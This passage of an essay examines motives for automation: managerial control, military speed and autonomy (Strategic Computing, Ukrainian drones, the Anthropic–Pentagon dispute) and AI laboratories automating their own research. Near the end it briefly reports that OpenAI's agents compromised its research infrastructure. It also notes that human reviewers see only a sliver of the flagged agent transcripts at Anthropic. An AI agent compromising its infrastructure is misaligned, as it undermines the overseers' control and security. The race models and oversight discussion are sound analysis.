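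Noble denied that control was just another way to raise profits. He argued that a machine that cuts more metal in an hour and one that stops workers from slowing down can look the same in a company's accounts, but only the second shifts power from workers to managers. A machine's profitability therefore does not prove that managers cared only about money. This similarity also makes Noble's theory harder to test, because nobody can tell from the accounts which motive mattered more.

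In 1984 The New York Review of Books published an exchange about his book. B. Kuttner, who ran a numerical-control company, wrote that about 90 per cent of numerically controlled machines were in small workshops, where experienced machinists controlled them and planned the cuts. The journalist James Fallows replied that, according to a 1983 survey, plants with more than 100 employees had 60 per cent of the machines. But those plants also had 60 per cent of all machine tools, so by then numerical control was no more concentrated in large plants than other machine tools were. Small workshops with no union to defeat were buying it too.

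### Do companies automate more where workers organise?

Karl Marx wrote that a whole history could be written of inventions made since 1830 as weapons against workers' revolts. The philosopher Pasquinelli similarly claims that employers introduce automation where workers resist most and labour is expensive. But he gives no figures, and the two conditions often occur together. Union members usually earn more than similar non-union workers, so an employer that replaces them may be trying to save money, avoid strikes or both.

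AI is a difficult case for a theory based on unions, because software developers were among the first workers whose tasks AI agents took over and few of them belong to a union. According to The New Republic's *Who Should Own the Robots?*, workers at a major American technology company first won a certified union in 2022. Developers have other bargaining power, because they are expensive to employ and can leave. A software engineer in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* dreads hearing colleagues ask why he doesn't just give a problem to Claude. He accepts the solutions but dislikes no longer being an authority.

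Employers can also use AI to control people without replacing them. Amazon workers have accused the company of using software to watch them and discourage organising, and one packer said it knew "every move you make". Jacobin's *AI Isn't Coming for Our Jobs. It's Coming for Our Wages* (2026) argues that employers will use AI to make jobs less skilled and keep wages down, though total employment may grow for a time. If so, employers who want control could create as much demand for monitoring software as for machine workers.

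### Lovely and the demand for general intelligence

The journalist Garrison Lovely applies the argument to the whole AI industry in his 2026 book *Obsolete*. In an extract adapted for Jacobin, *The Bosses’ Oldest Dream* (2026), he writes that managers "from Babbage to Bezos" have resented the ways people fall short of maximum output, and that saving money is only part of automation's appeal. He cites a 2025 World Economic Forum survey of more than 1,000 large employers, in which over 40 per cent planned to cut staff by 2030 because of automation. The survey supports his claim that employers want to replace people, but an employer that cared only about wages could give the same answer.

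The book's prologue, which Lovely published in *“Sam Altman Would Hate It.” My Book Obsolete is Available for Preorder*, gives a different reason for building AGI. Lovely calls human labour "messy" because people take a long time to raise and educate, need food and shelter, and can do only a limited amount of work. This reason is closer to Mechanize's argument about economic growth than to Braverman's argument about control, because a shortage of workers would limit an economy even if every worker were obedient.

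Employers who want obedient machines can help pay for AI research, but they do not need machines with general intelligence. Managers wanted numerical control even though it had no intelligence. An insurer that wants to depend less on its clerks needs a system that settles claims, whether or not it can do anything else.

The insurer might not gain much independence either. During the night shift at Lynn, a faulty program could leave a machine idle until the programmers came back to work. An insurer that replaced its clerks with a rented AI system would no longer have to bargain with the clerks, but it would have to accept the developer's prices and terms or find another supplier.

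## The military motive: speed, reach and manpower

Armed forces share many of an employer's reasons for replacing people, but delays can do them far more harm because they face an enemy. A gunner who takes an extra minute may lose the ship, so governments may want an autonomous machine even if it costs more than a person. They can also pay for research that few companies would fund, as the US Air Force did with numerical control.

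### Reasons for taking the person out

The need for speed is the clearest military case for replacing people with machines. A missile that flies at one kilometre a second and appears over the horizon 25 kilometres away will hit a ship in 25 seconds. In that time the crew would have to notice it, decide that it was hostile, choose a weapon and fire. Many warships therefore carry guns that can detect, track and shoot at missiles automatically once the crew has switched on that mode. *Strategic Computing* (1983), a research plan by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), gives the same reason for relying almost completely on automated systems to defend against nuclear missiles. But most military decisions allow more time. An officer planning next week's supply convoys can have a program draft the plan in minutes, then take an hour to judge it.

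Jamming is a weaker reason to replace the pilot. An enemy can block the radio link to a remotely controlled drone. A drone that recognises its target and steers itself can carry on without the link, so it replaces the pilot for at least the last part of the flight. But Russia and Ukraine also fly drones that trail a thin optical fibre, which carries the pilot's commands and is immune to jamming. The fibre can snag and limits the drone's range, but a person stays in control until the end. An underwater drone crossing an ocean cannot be controlled this way and must make its own decisions.

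Remote control already takes the pilot out of the aircraft, so reducing casualties does not usually require autonomy. Remote control offers less protection when a short-range link keeps the pilot and crew near the front, where the enemy can find and attack them.

Remote control is less help with a shortage of recruits, because every drone in the air still needs a pilot. The US Army missed its 2022 recruiting target of 60,000 by about 15,000, although it met its targets in 2024 and 2025. To reduce the number of pilots it needs, a military must have each operator supervise several drones, which then have to fly themselves between the operator's decisions. Tools that assist people can also reduce staffing. DARPA says that its Personalized Assistant that Learns, a program to help commanders make decisions, was also a way to reduce the need for large command staffs. The commander, like Engelbart's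 imaginary architect, gets a tool that does some of the work of human assistants.

Cost can favour either a remotely piloted drone or one that guides itself. Suppose a remotely piloted drone costs $500 and hits its target 15 per cent of the time. Each hit then takes an average of 6.7 drones and costs about $3,300. If a guidance computer adds $200 to the price of each drone and raises the hit rate to 75 per cent, each hit costs about $930. But if the enemy had no jammers and the pilot could also hit 75 per cent of targets, the computer would be a waste of money. The prices are invented, but the hit rates are the midpoints of estimates for Ukrainian drones published in 2025 by Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank.

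### Strategic Computing

The American military paid for machines to help people as well as machines to replace them. The Air Force funded Engelbart's report on augmentation. In 1962, Licklider set up the computing office at ARPA, as DARPA was then called. He campaigned there for computers as "human helpmates", according to *Strategic Computing* (Roland and Shiman, 2002), a history that DARPA commissioned and then stopped funding. The office also supported the AI laboratories at Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and MIT.

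DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which ran from 1983 to 1993, funded both machines to replace people and machines to assist them. It expected to spend about $600 million in the first five years. Of the $295 million planned for the first three, only $48 million, or 16 per cent, was for military applications. More than half was for a "technology base" of faster computers and software for vision, speech and reasoning, which could serve either purpose.

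The Autonomous Land Vehicle project aimed to replace a driver. DARPA imagined a reconnaissance vehicle that would travel up to 50 kilometres across country, at up to 60 kilometres an hour, and report what it found. The aerospace company Martin Marietta built the vehicle. According to Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot’s Associate, and Battle Management*, at its first demonstration in May 1985 it followed a road for about 1,000 metres in about 1,000 seconds, a slow walking pace.

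By the summer of 1987 the vehicle could choose its own route and drive around gullies and bushes. But changes in light and shadow made it behave differently from one day to the next, and one program for avoiding obstacles worked on the demonstration road but not in a car park. Martin Marietta spent so much time preparing demonstrations that it had little left for the research they were supposed to encourage. DARPA cancelled the project in April 1988, after spending more than $13 million on its first phase.

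The second project, the Pilot's Associate, was designed to help fighter pilots by monitoring the aircraft's systems, suggesting tactics and revising the mission plan, "not replacing but complementing the pilot" in DARPA's words. In a simulated flight in March 1988 it dealt with a stuck fuel valve and advised the pilot on evasive action, but it needed 180 minutes to do 30 minutes' worth of calculations. Its separate programs sometimes gave conflicting advice. It also could not recognise some manoeuvres well enough to predict what would happen next, and it never went into service.

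The third project, battle management, helped naval officers plan. Its developers installed a test system near the Pacific Fleet's operational headquarters at Pearl Harbor, gave it the same data the headquarters received, and improved it as officers tried it out. Good Science Project reports that by 1987 the system could take as little as 90 minutes to do some tasks that had previously taken fifteen hours.

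The only clear success of the three was a tool, but so was one of the two failures. What the machines had to perceive probably mattered more than whether they were tools. Fleet planners worked with reports that people had already put into words and numbers, whereas the vehicle and the cockpit assistant had to make sense of a scene that changed every second. Computers are much better at this now, so the results are weak evidence about whether a substitute would fail today.

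The Air Force and the Navy helped to pay for their AI assistants, but the Army saw no need for a robotic vehicle and committed no money to developing one. One officer complained that the vehicle was huge, slow and painted white, which would make it an easy target. The demand for a substitute came from DARPA, whose managers wanted a hard problem that would advance research on machine vision.

DARPA chose the programme's military applications partly to win money from Congress. Robert Kahn, who conceived the programme, wanted to fund the technology base and see what became possible. DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, thought Congress would not pay for anything so vague and insisted on naming systems that soldiers, sailors and pilots would use. A military justification for AI research therefore may not reflect what the researchers, or even the armed forces, want.

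By the time the programme ended on 30 June 1993, DARPA had spent just over $1 billion on it and had moved on to building faster computers for scientific problems. Roland and Shiman conclude that the programme never achieved the promised machine intelligence, although its work on speech recognition met or exceeded its goals.

Interest in replacing drivers continued, and in 2000 Congress set a goal that a third of the military's ground combat vehicles operate without a crew by 2015. DARPA then held a race for driverless vehicles across the Mojave Desert in 2004. None finished, but five completed a similar race the next year, and some of the engineers who took part later developed driverless cars. The military missed the 2015 goal by a wide margin.

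### Human judgment and the war in Ukraine

The Pentagon's main rule on these weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

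This standard does not require a person to approve every shot. An officer can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where to activate a weapon, for how long and against which kind of target. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before developers begin formal work on them and again before troops receive them. The directive exempts from this review some human-supervised systems that defend ships and bases against attacks that may be too fast for anyone to approve each shot.

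The definition is hard to apply. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, writes that nobody can agree on what the term "autonomous weapons" means. With many drones in Ukraine, a pilot flies the drone towards the enemy and picks a target on a screen, then software keeps the drone on course for the last few hundred metres. The Pentagon would probably call such a drone semi-autonomous because a person chose the target, even though software steers it at the end.

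Bondar estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of Ukrainian drones that hit their targets from 10-20 per cent to 70-80 per cent. These figures did not come from a controlled trial, and conditions at the front change quickly, but even half that improvement would give an army a strong reason to automate a drone's final approach.

A better-known estimate, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*, is that drones cause about 70 per cent of Russian casualties. It is much weaker evidence about autonomy, because it covers drones of every kind and people fly most of them by remote control. It shows that cheap machines can replace artillery and aircraft, but not that they can operate without pilots.

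American budgets mix the two in the same way. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy in fiscal year 2026, about 1.4 per cent of its total request. This was the first time autonomy had its own budget category. Around $9.4 billion of the autonomy request was for "unmanned and remotely operated" aircraft. An earlier programme, Replicator, sought about $1 billion over 2024 and 2025 to supply thousands of cheap drones by August 2025, but according to press reports only hundreds had been delivered by then.

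The Pentagon has since reorganised to buy more. In July 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned systems (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). Hegseth said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it". He also pointed to cheap computing and commercial manufacturing, which let more countries make precise weapons at low cost. Cheap drones give the Pentagon a reason to buy more machines, but not autonomous ones unless it runs short of pilots or radio links.

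### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute over how far AI may replace human judgment in war reached the courts. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 and signed a $200 million contract with the company that July, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). In September 2025 the Pentagon insisted that the models be available for all lawful uses. Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to a court filing cited in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

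Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained the two limits in a statement in February 2026. He said that the best AI systems were not yet reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence. On surveillance, he argued that AI could combine scattered, individually harmless data into a complete picture of anyone's life. Governments have always needed people to read the data they collect, and a machine that replaces those people removes a practical limit on how many citizens a government can watch.

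The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, replied that the department had no interest in either use. It objected to a supplier deciding which lawful operations the military could carry out. If both sides meant what they said, neither wanted Claude to run a fully autonomous weapon in 2026, and they were arguing about who would decide whether it should later.

On 4 March, Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which stopped defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. He relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of the designations for violating the company's right to free speech. She found that the government had wanted to make "a public example" of Anthropic for criticising it, and could not articulate a basis for believing that the company would sabotage its model, according to ABC News'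 *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that because Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that the company would change the model to block work the Pentagon considered necessary. The majority had "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, but held that the law depends on a company's actions, whatever its motives (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The ruling does not stop the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

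ABC News reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because, in her view, a contractor that openly enforces limits on its own product is not the kind of risk the law was meant to cover. The majority's reading is broad, since almost any software company controls what its product will do. The Pentagon's concern is reasonable, because an officer who discovered a restriction during an operation would have no time to negotiate. But the Pentagon could have dealt with a restriction the company had disclosed by buying a different model, without blacklisting the company.

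Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had extended a law about hostile foreign actors so that it could apply to every government contractor. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The court had not decided by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018, though three cases is a small sample.

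Anthropic's refusal is a rare example of an AI developer accepting a cost to stop its product from replacing a person in a particular task. The contract was worth only about 0.3 per cent of the company's current annual revenue, but the designation also threatened its sales to defence contractors. The company refused for reasons of safety and civil liberties, not to protect soldiers' jobs, and it still let the military use Claude for planning and analysis.

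### Rivalry between states

The military argument for building AGI depends on rivalry between countries. A drone can steer itself without AGI, but a system that could do most intellectual work could improve a country's weapons, intelligence gathering, hacking and industry at the same time, so a country without one might fall behind in all of them. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. If he is right, a state that chose to hold back would let its rival dominate it.

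Similar fears helped to launch Strategic Computing. In the early 1980s Japan began its Fifth Generation project to build computers for AI, and Roland and Shiman write that this alarmed many members of Congress more than the Soviet Union did. The project strengthened Japan's computer industry, but America's lead in AI grew over the following decade. Even some supporters of Strategic Computing later said that Japan had been heading in the wrong direction before the United States responded. Congress could not have known this in 1983, but the episode shows that a government can easily overestimate a rival's research.

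Critics of the rivalry argument also doubt that hurried systems would work. DARPA's own plan describes a radar that automatically followed approaching aircraft. The enemy, who had the same radar, sent four aircraft in a group that split up in four directions as it came over the horizon. The radar kept pointing at the middle of the group until it had lost all four. Soldiers in the field could see the problem, but programmers at home needed several days to fix it.

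DARPA took this as a reason to build more intelligent machines that could adapt. A critic could equally take it as a warning that an enemy will look for situations the designers did not foresee. One trick may also defeat thousands of drones that run the same software, whereas human pilots would not all fall for it in the same way.

Escalation is a separate danger, even if the machines work as designed. If each side's systems respond to the other's within seconds, a patrol that comes too close could start a battle before either government knows about it. DARPA noted that commanders were particularly worried about autonomous systems in the transition from peace to war, when the rules for using force may change quickly. A month before DARPA finished its plan, a Soviet early-warning system reported five American missiles on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had a few minutes to think,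 which a fully automatic system would not have taken. He judged correctly that it was a false alarm, partly because a real attack would have involved many more missiles.

The last criticism is that states may create the race by expecting it. Suppose two states can each race to build general AI or hold back, and each values the outcomes as follows.

| | The other state holds back | The other state races |
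|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 8 | 4 |

Both states would prefer that neither raced. But if this state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average, while racing is worth 8*p* + 4(1 − *p*), or 4 + 4*p*. Holding back is better only if *p* is more than two-thirds. A state that puts the chance at 60 per cent will therefore race, and its rival will see this as confirming its own suspicions.

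In this example, inspections or a treaty could make each state confident enough to stop. They would not work if racing alone were worth 12 instead of 8, because racing would then be better whatever the other state did. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much the winner would gain. Aschenbrenner thinks the gain would be enormous, but someone who expects a hastily built superintelligence to escape its makers' control would estimate a far lower value, perhaps lower than that of losing to a careful rival.

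*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that a state close to dominating the others through AI should expect them to sabotage its project. This would reduce the value of racing, but states that rely on threats of sabotage would also risk misjudging them.

A state with rivals has reason to want the most powerful AI it can get, which is not always the AI that needs the fewest people. If officers working with an AI system made better decisions than the system did alone, a competitive state would keep the officers.

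### Teams of people and machines

The case for such teams is that people and machines make different mistakes. A machine can watch a hundred radar tracks without getting tired, while an officer may know that an airliner is running late or that a ceasefire began an hour ago. The US Air Force is testing jet drones to accompany piloted fighters. The drones would fly themselves after the pilot assigned them a task, so one pilot could direct several of them and still decide what to attack.

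A human-machine team is only better if the person has the time and information to disagree with the machine. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British jet and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The system had mistaken both aircraft for missiles, and although there were people in the loop, they had only moments to question what their displays showed.

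A machine that can act without waiting for a person may also defeat human opponents. In a DARPA contest in 2020, an AI program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the program its opponent's exact position, which no real aircraft could do, but the program's speed and precision would still matter with worse information.

A person can become the slowest part of the process even in work that suits a team. Suppose a fleet commander needs half an hour to think about a plan. When the planning itself took fifteen hours, that half hour was about 3 per cent of the total time. It rose to 25 per cent after the Navy's program cut the planning to 90 minutes. If a newer program could plan in a second, the commander would account for almost all the delay, and the half hour would look more wasteful with every improvement in the software.

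The Navy could respond by giving the commander less time, by asking for approval of general rules instead of individual plans, or by letting the program act unless the commander objected. Each change would make the program less a tool and more a substitute for the commander, even though nobody had decided to replace the commander. Whether the Navy would gain from this depends on how quickly the enemy can respond. Taking half an hour to think could be fatal if the enemy needs only a minute, but would matter little if it needs a day.

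## The race to automate research

AI companies are also trying to automate the work of their own researchers. OpenAI plans to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, Heaven (2026) reports that the company has made this its "North Star" for the next few years. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center". Anthropic already measures how much of its research Claude leads.

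Saving wages is probably a minor reason for automating research. A laboratory that paid 2,000 researchers a million dollars a year each would spend $2 billion, less than 3 per cent of what Anthropic has committed to spend on computing over twelve months. The companies want faster research, partly because of what they hope to discover and partly because they fear a rival will speed up first.

### Discovery and the feedback loop

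The early motto of DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that powerful AI could bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He imagined a "virtual biologist" that would design and direct experiments, as a professor directs graduate students, rather than only analyse data.

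OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar reasons. The company expects automated research to make advanced AI cheaper and to help with alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. It adds that these benefits do not settle whether to pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. OpenAI admits that it does not yet know how to fully reach that stage safely.

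The idea is much older than OpenAI. I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing during the Second World War, argued in 1965 that a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. People would then never need to invent anything else, as long as they could keep the machine under control.

Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how fast the problems get harder. Suppose that each step of progress doubles the speed of research, and that the first step takes 12 months. If every step required the same amount of work, the second would take six months and the third three. But later discoveries usually take more work than earlier ones. If each step required twice as much work as the last, each would still take 12 months. If each required three times as much, the second would take 18 months and the third 27.

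In the fast case, a small lead grows. A laboratory that starts six months before its rival has made one year's worth of progress by month 12, while the rival has made half a year's worth. By month 21, the leader has made three years' worth and the rival one and a half. The gap in progress has tripled, though the rival is still six months behind on the calendar. If problems get harder as quickly as research gets faster, the gap stays the same.

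Anthropic says one of its core convictions is that improvements in AI are "compounding over time". A company that believes this has reason to automate research early, even if its AI agents are at first worse value than human researchers. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a more than 60 per cent chance that an AI model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028.

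### What the companies measured

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that, by its own measurements, it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was running agents for 3.1 workdays for every human workday, and the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers.

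The 3.1 figure measures how long agents ran, so a researcher who starts four agents and throws away three of the results still adds the time of all four. As eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, the figure does not measure how many researchers the agents could replace.

OpenAI also tried to measure results by having an AI agent classify researchers' requests as successes or failures. It left out requests whose outcome was uncertain. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and OpenAI's definition of an intern includes longer tasks than those.

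The agents have taken over some work that colleagues used to do. OpenAI reports that several teams held office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding sessions. High-level planning still makes up a minimal share of what the agents write.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic introduced an index meant to measure who leads the work. It rates research tasks on a scale developed by Epoch AI, from level 0 (no AI) to level 5 (AI working with no person involved). At level 3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. This is much the same as the delegation Unger and Narayanan describe.

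Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to Raj's *AI is now building AI*. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated level 3 or above, and none was rated level 5. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so a model that overrated Claude's contribution would have inflated the result. The levels are also broad, so a modest improvement could move many tasks from level 3 to level 4 at once, though tasks at level 4 still need a person.

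Much of the safety monitoring is automatic too. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any given time. Software checks every action and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, and people see about 50 of them.

In May, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had already reviewed the section on AI research in Anthropic's February risk report and judged its conclusion inadequately supported. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its sample size and framing and because people answer such questions unreliably.

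### METR's investigation

METR researchers then examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff from 12 August to 29 October. They found that since October 2025 the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before on Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, they estimated that the pace had roughly doubled, though it could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

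METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the change. It attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called this number very uncertain.

These findings, published on 5 November, weaken what had been the best evidence against a feedback loop. In its September system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing the model's tests, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling of pace attributable to AI. According to Mowshowitz in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the card estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included models that Anthropic had not released.

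Anthropic's finding and METR's are closer than they look. If the pace rose by 90 per cent and AI caused 80 per cent of that rise, AI alone brought it to about 1.7 times the old pace, just short of a doubling. That is still a large effect, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

The evidence of acceleration calls for caution. The index measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers cannot check METR's reasoning. METR takes no payment for such work, however, and it still published its view that Anthropic's public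 risk report in August "understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

Anthropic's employees thought the effect was much larger. In informal polls, those using the most capable internal model reported being around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

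Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains the difference. If AI does a share *p* of the work *k* times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the whole job goes 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p*/*k*) times as fast. With 55 per cent of the work done twelve times as fast, the whole job goes only about twice as fast. Even if that 55 per cent took no time, the whole job would go only about 2.2 times as fast. Anthropic says it has met this problem because Claude produces so much code that human review has become the slow step, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The natural response is to automate the review as well.

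So far, though, most of the evidence is of AI assisting researchers rather than replacing them. Anthropic's staff told METR that their research advances mainly with AI assistance, not through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that autonomous contributions would soon matter more. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished research questions from two projects. The agents did all the engineering, but the original researchers rejected both resulting papers. Two papers are a very small sample, and the researchers may have judged someone else's answer to their own question too harshly.

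Agents do much better at repeating research that people have already done, where they do not have to decide what is worth studying. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark in which a model receives a published paper's code and data and has to reproduce the results. The success rate was about 20 per cent in 2024, and fifteen months later models were scoring near the maximum.

### Why each laboratory speeds up

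In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of a race to develop powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise works safely.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

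In this example, two laboratories have an enmity of 1. Neither knows its own capability or the other's, and every capability from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each can take full precautions or cut *s* to 0.8 to move faster. The table gives the first laboratory's chance of building the AI safely, which is also the value it puts on each outcome.

| | Rival takes full precautions | Rival cuts corners |
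|---|---|---|
| This laboratory takes full precautions | 50% | 32% |
| This laboratory cuts corners | 54% | 40% |

If only this laboratory cuts corners, it wins the race 68 per cent of the time and avoids disaster in 80 per cent of those cases, so its chance of winning without disaster is 54 per cent. It does better by cutting corners whatever the rival does, so trust alone would not stop this race, although it could for the two states in the earlier example. The rival reasons in the same way, so both cut corners and each has a 40 per cent chance, when each could have had 50 per cent if neither had done so.

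Once both laboratories have cut *s* to 0.8, each still gains by cutting it a little more. Armstrong and colleagues show that with *n* teams and a highest possible capability of µ, the teams stop cutting at *s* = µ ÷ (*en*). If the formula gives 1 or more, they keep full precautions. In this example *s* falls to 0.5, which leaves a 50 per cent chance of disaster and gives each laboratory a 25 per cent chance of succeeding.

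If the laboratories disliked losing to each other half as much, the formula would give 1 and both would take full precautions. Adding teams usually makes disaster more likely. More surprisingly, giving teams more information usually does too. The next table shows the chance of disaster under the model's formulas, again with a highest capability of 1.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
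|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking risks, and a leader takes risks when it can see a rival close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic publish figures on their progress so that the public can judge it, but rivals read them too, which could encourage such risks. If each laboratory already has a good idea of its own strength, the relevant comparison is between the last two columns. In these examples, publication does no harm, and it helps when enmity is low.

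Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, defended the redactions to METR's report by saying that full disclosure risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the information commercially sensitive. The model does not cover the risk he described, because its teams learn only how capable their rivals are, not how to go faster themselves.

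The model also assumes that one team wins everything. Real laboratories release new AI systems every few months, and several can stay in business at once. That should reduce the value of coming first, unless the feedback loop lets the leader extend its lead. The model also fixes each team's capability at the start. If automated research made the leader more capable during the race, laboratories would have more reason to take risks early.

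In the model, carelessness has no consequences until somebody wins, but in practice it can slow a laboratory down. In July, after discovering that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Customers may also avoid unreliable products, which gives companies a commercial reason to take some precautions.

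Restricting one project can also shift effort to others. In August OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because of early evidence that it might be dangerously good at hacking. In the training work OpenAI analysed, the computing power assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent the following week. Increased work on other models offset about 85 per cent of that fall.

The model also assumes that every laboratory would prefer all of them to be careful. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both urged a slower pace in September. Anthropic has argued that if one laboratory paused alone, only who leads would change, which is the reasoning in the first table. But a company that simply wanted to win would say the same thing, so Anthropic's words are weak evidence that it would choose restraint.

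### Does discovery need a substitute for the scientist?

DeepMind's AlphaFold is the best-known case of AI speeding up a science. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from its sequence of amino acids. Determining a structure in a laboratory can take months or years. By 2022 DeepMind had released predictions for about 200 million proteins, and two of AlphaFold's developers later shared a Nobel prize.

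AlphaFold automated only one part of a biologist's work, predicting the structure of proteins. A biologist still chooses which protein to study, decides whether to trust the prediction, and tests what follows from it. DeepMind thus achieved some of what its motto promised with a tool that has no general intelligence or goals of its own.

The argument for going further than AlphaFold is that people had done most of the hard work before it existed. They had spent decades determining the protein structures it learned from, and they had a clear way to score its predictions. Most scientific questions do not have thousands of solved examples. An agent that could find a promising question, collect the data and train its own prediction program would do both AlphaFold's work and that of the DeepMind researchers who built it. Amodei's virtual biologist is an agent of this kind.

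An automated researcher would still have to wait for physical experiments to finish. If people spend two years of a ten-year drug project thinking and eight growing cells and running trials, a researcher who thought instantly would save at most two years, unless better ideas also meant fewer experiments. A good prediction tool could also save some of the time spent on experiments by helping people choose which ones to skip.

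AI research has fewer delays of this sort. An agent can write a program, train a small model and check its score without any laboratory work, so a person who has to approve each step is more likely to be the bottleneck. This makes AI research more tempting to automate than biology, although OpenAI expects computing power to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

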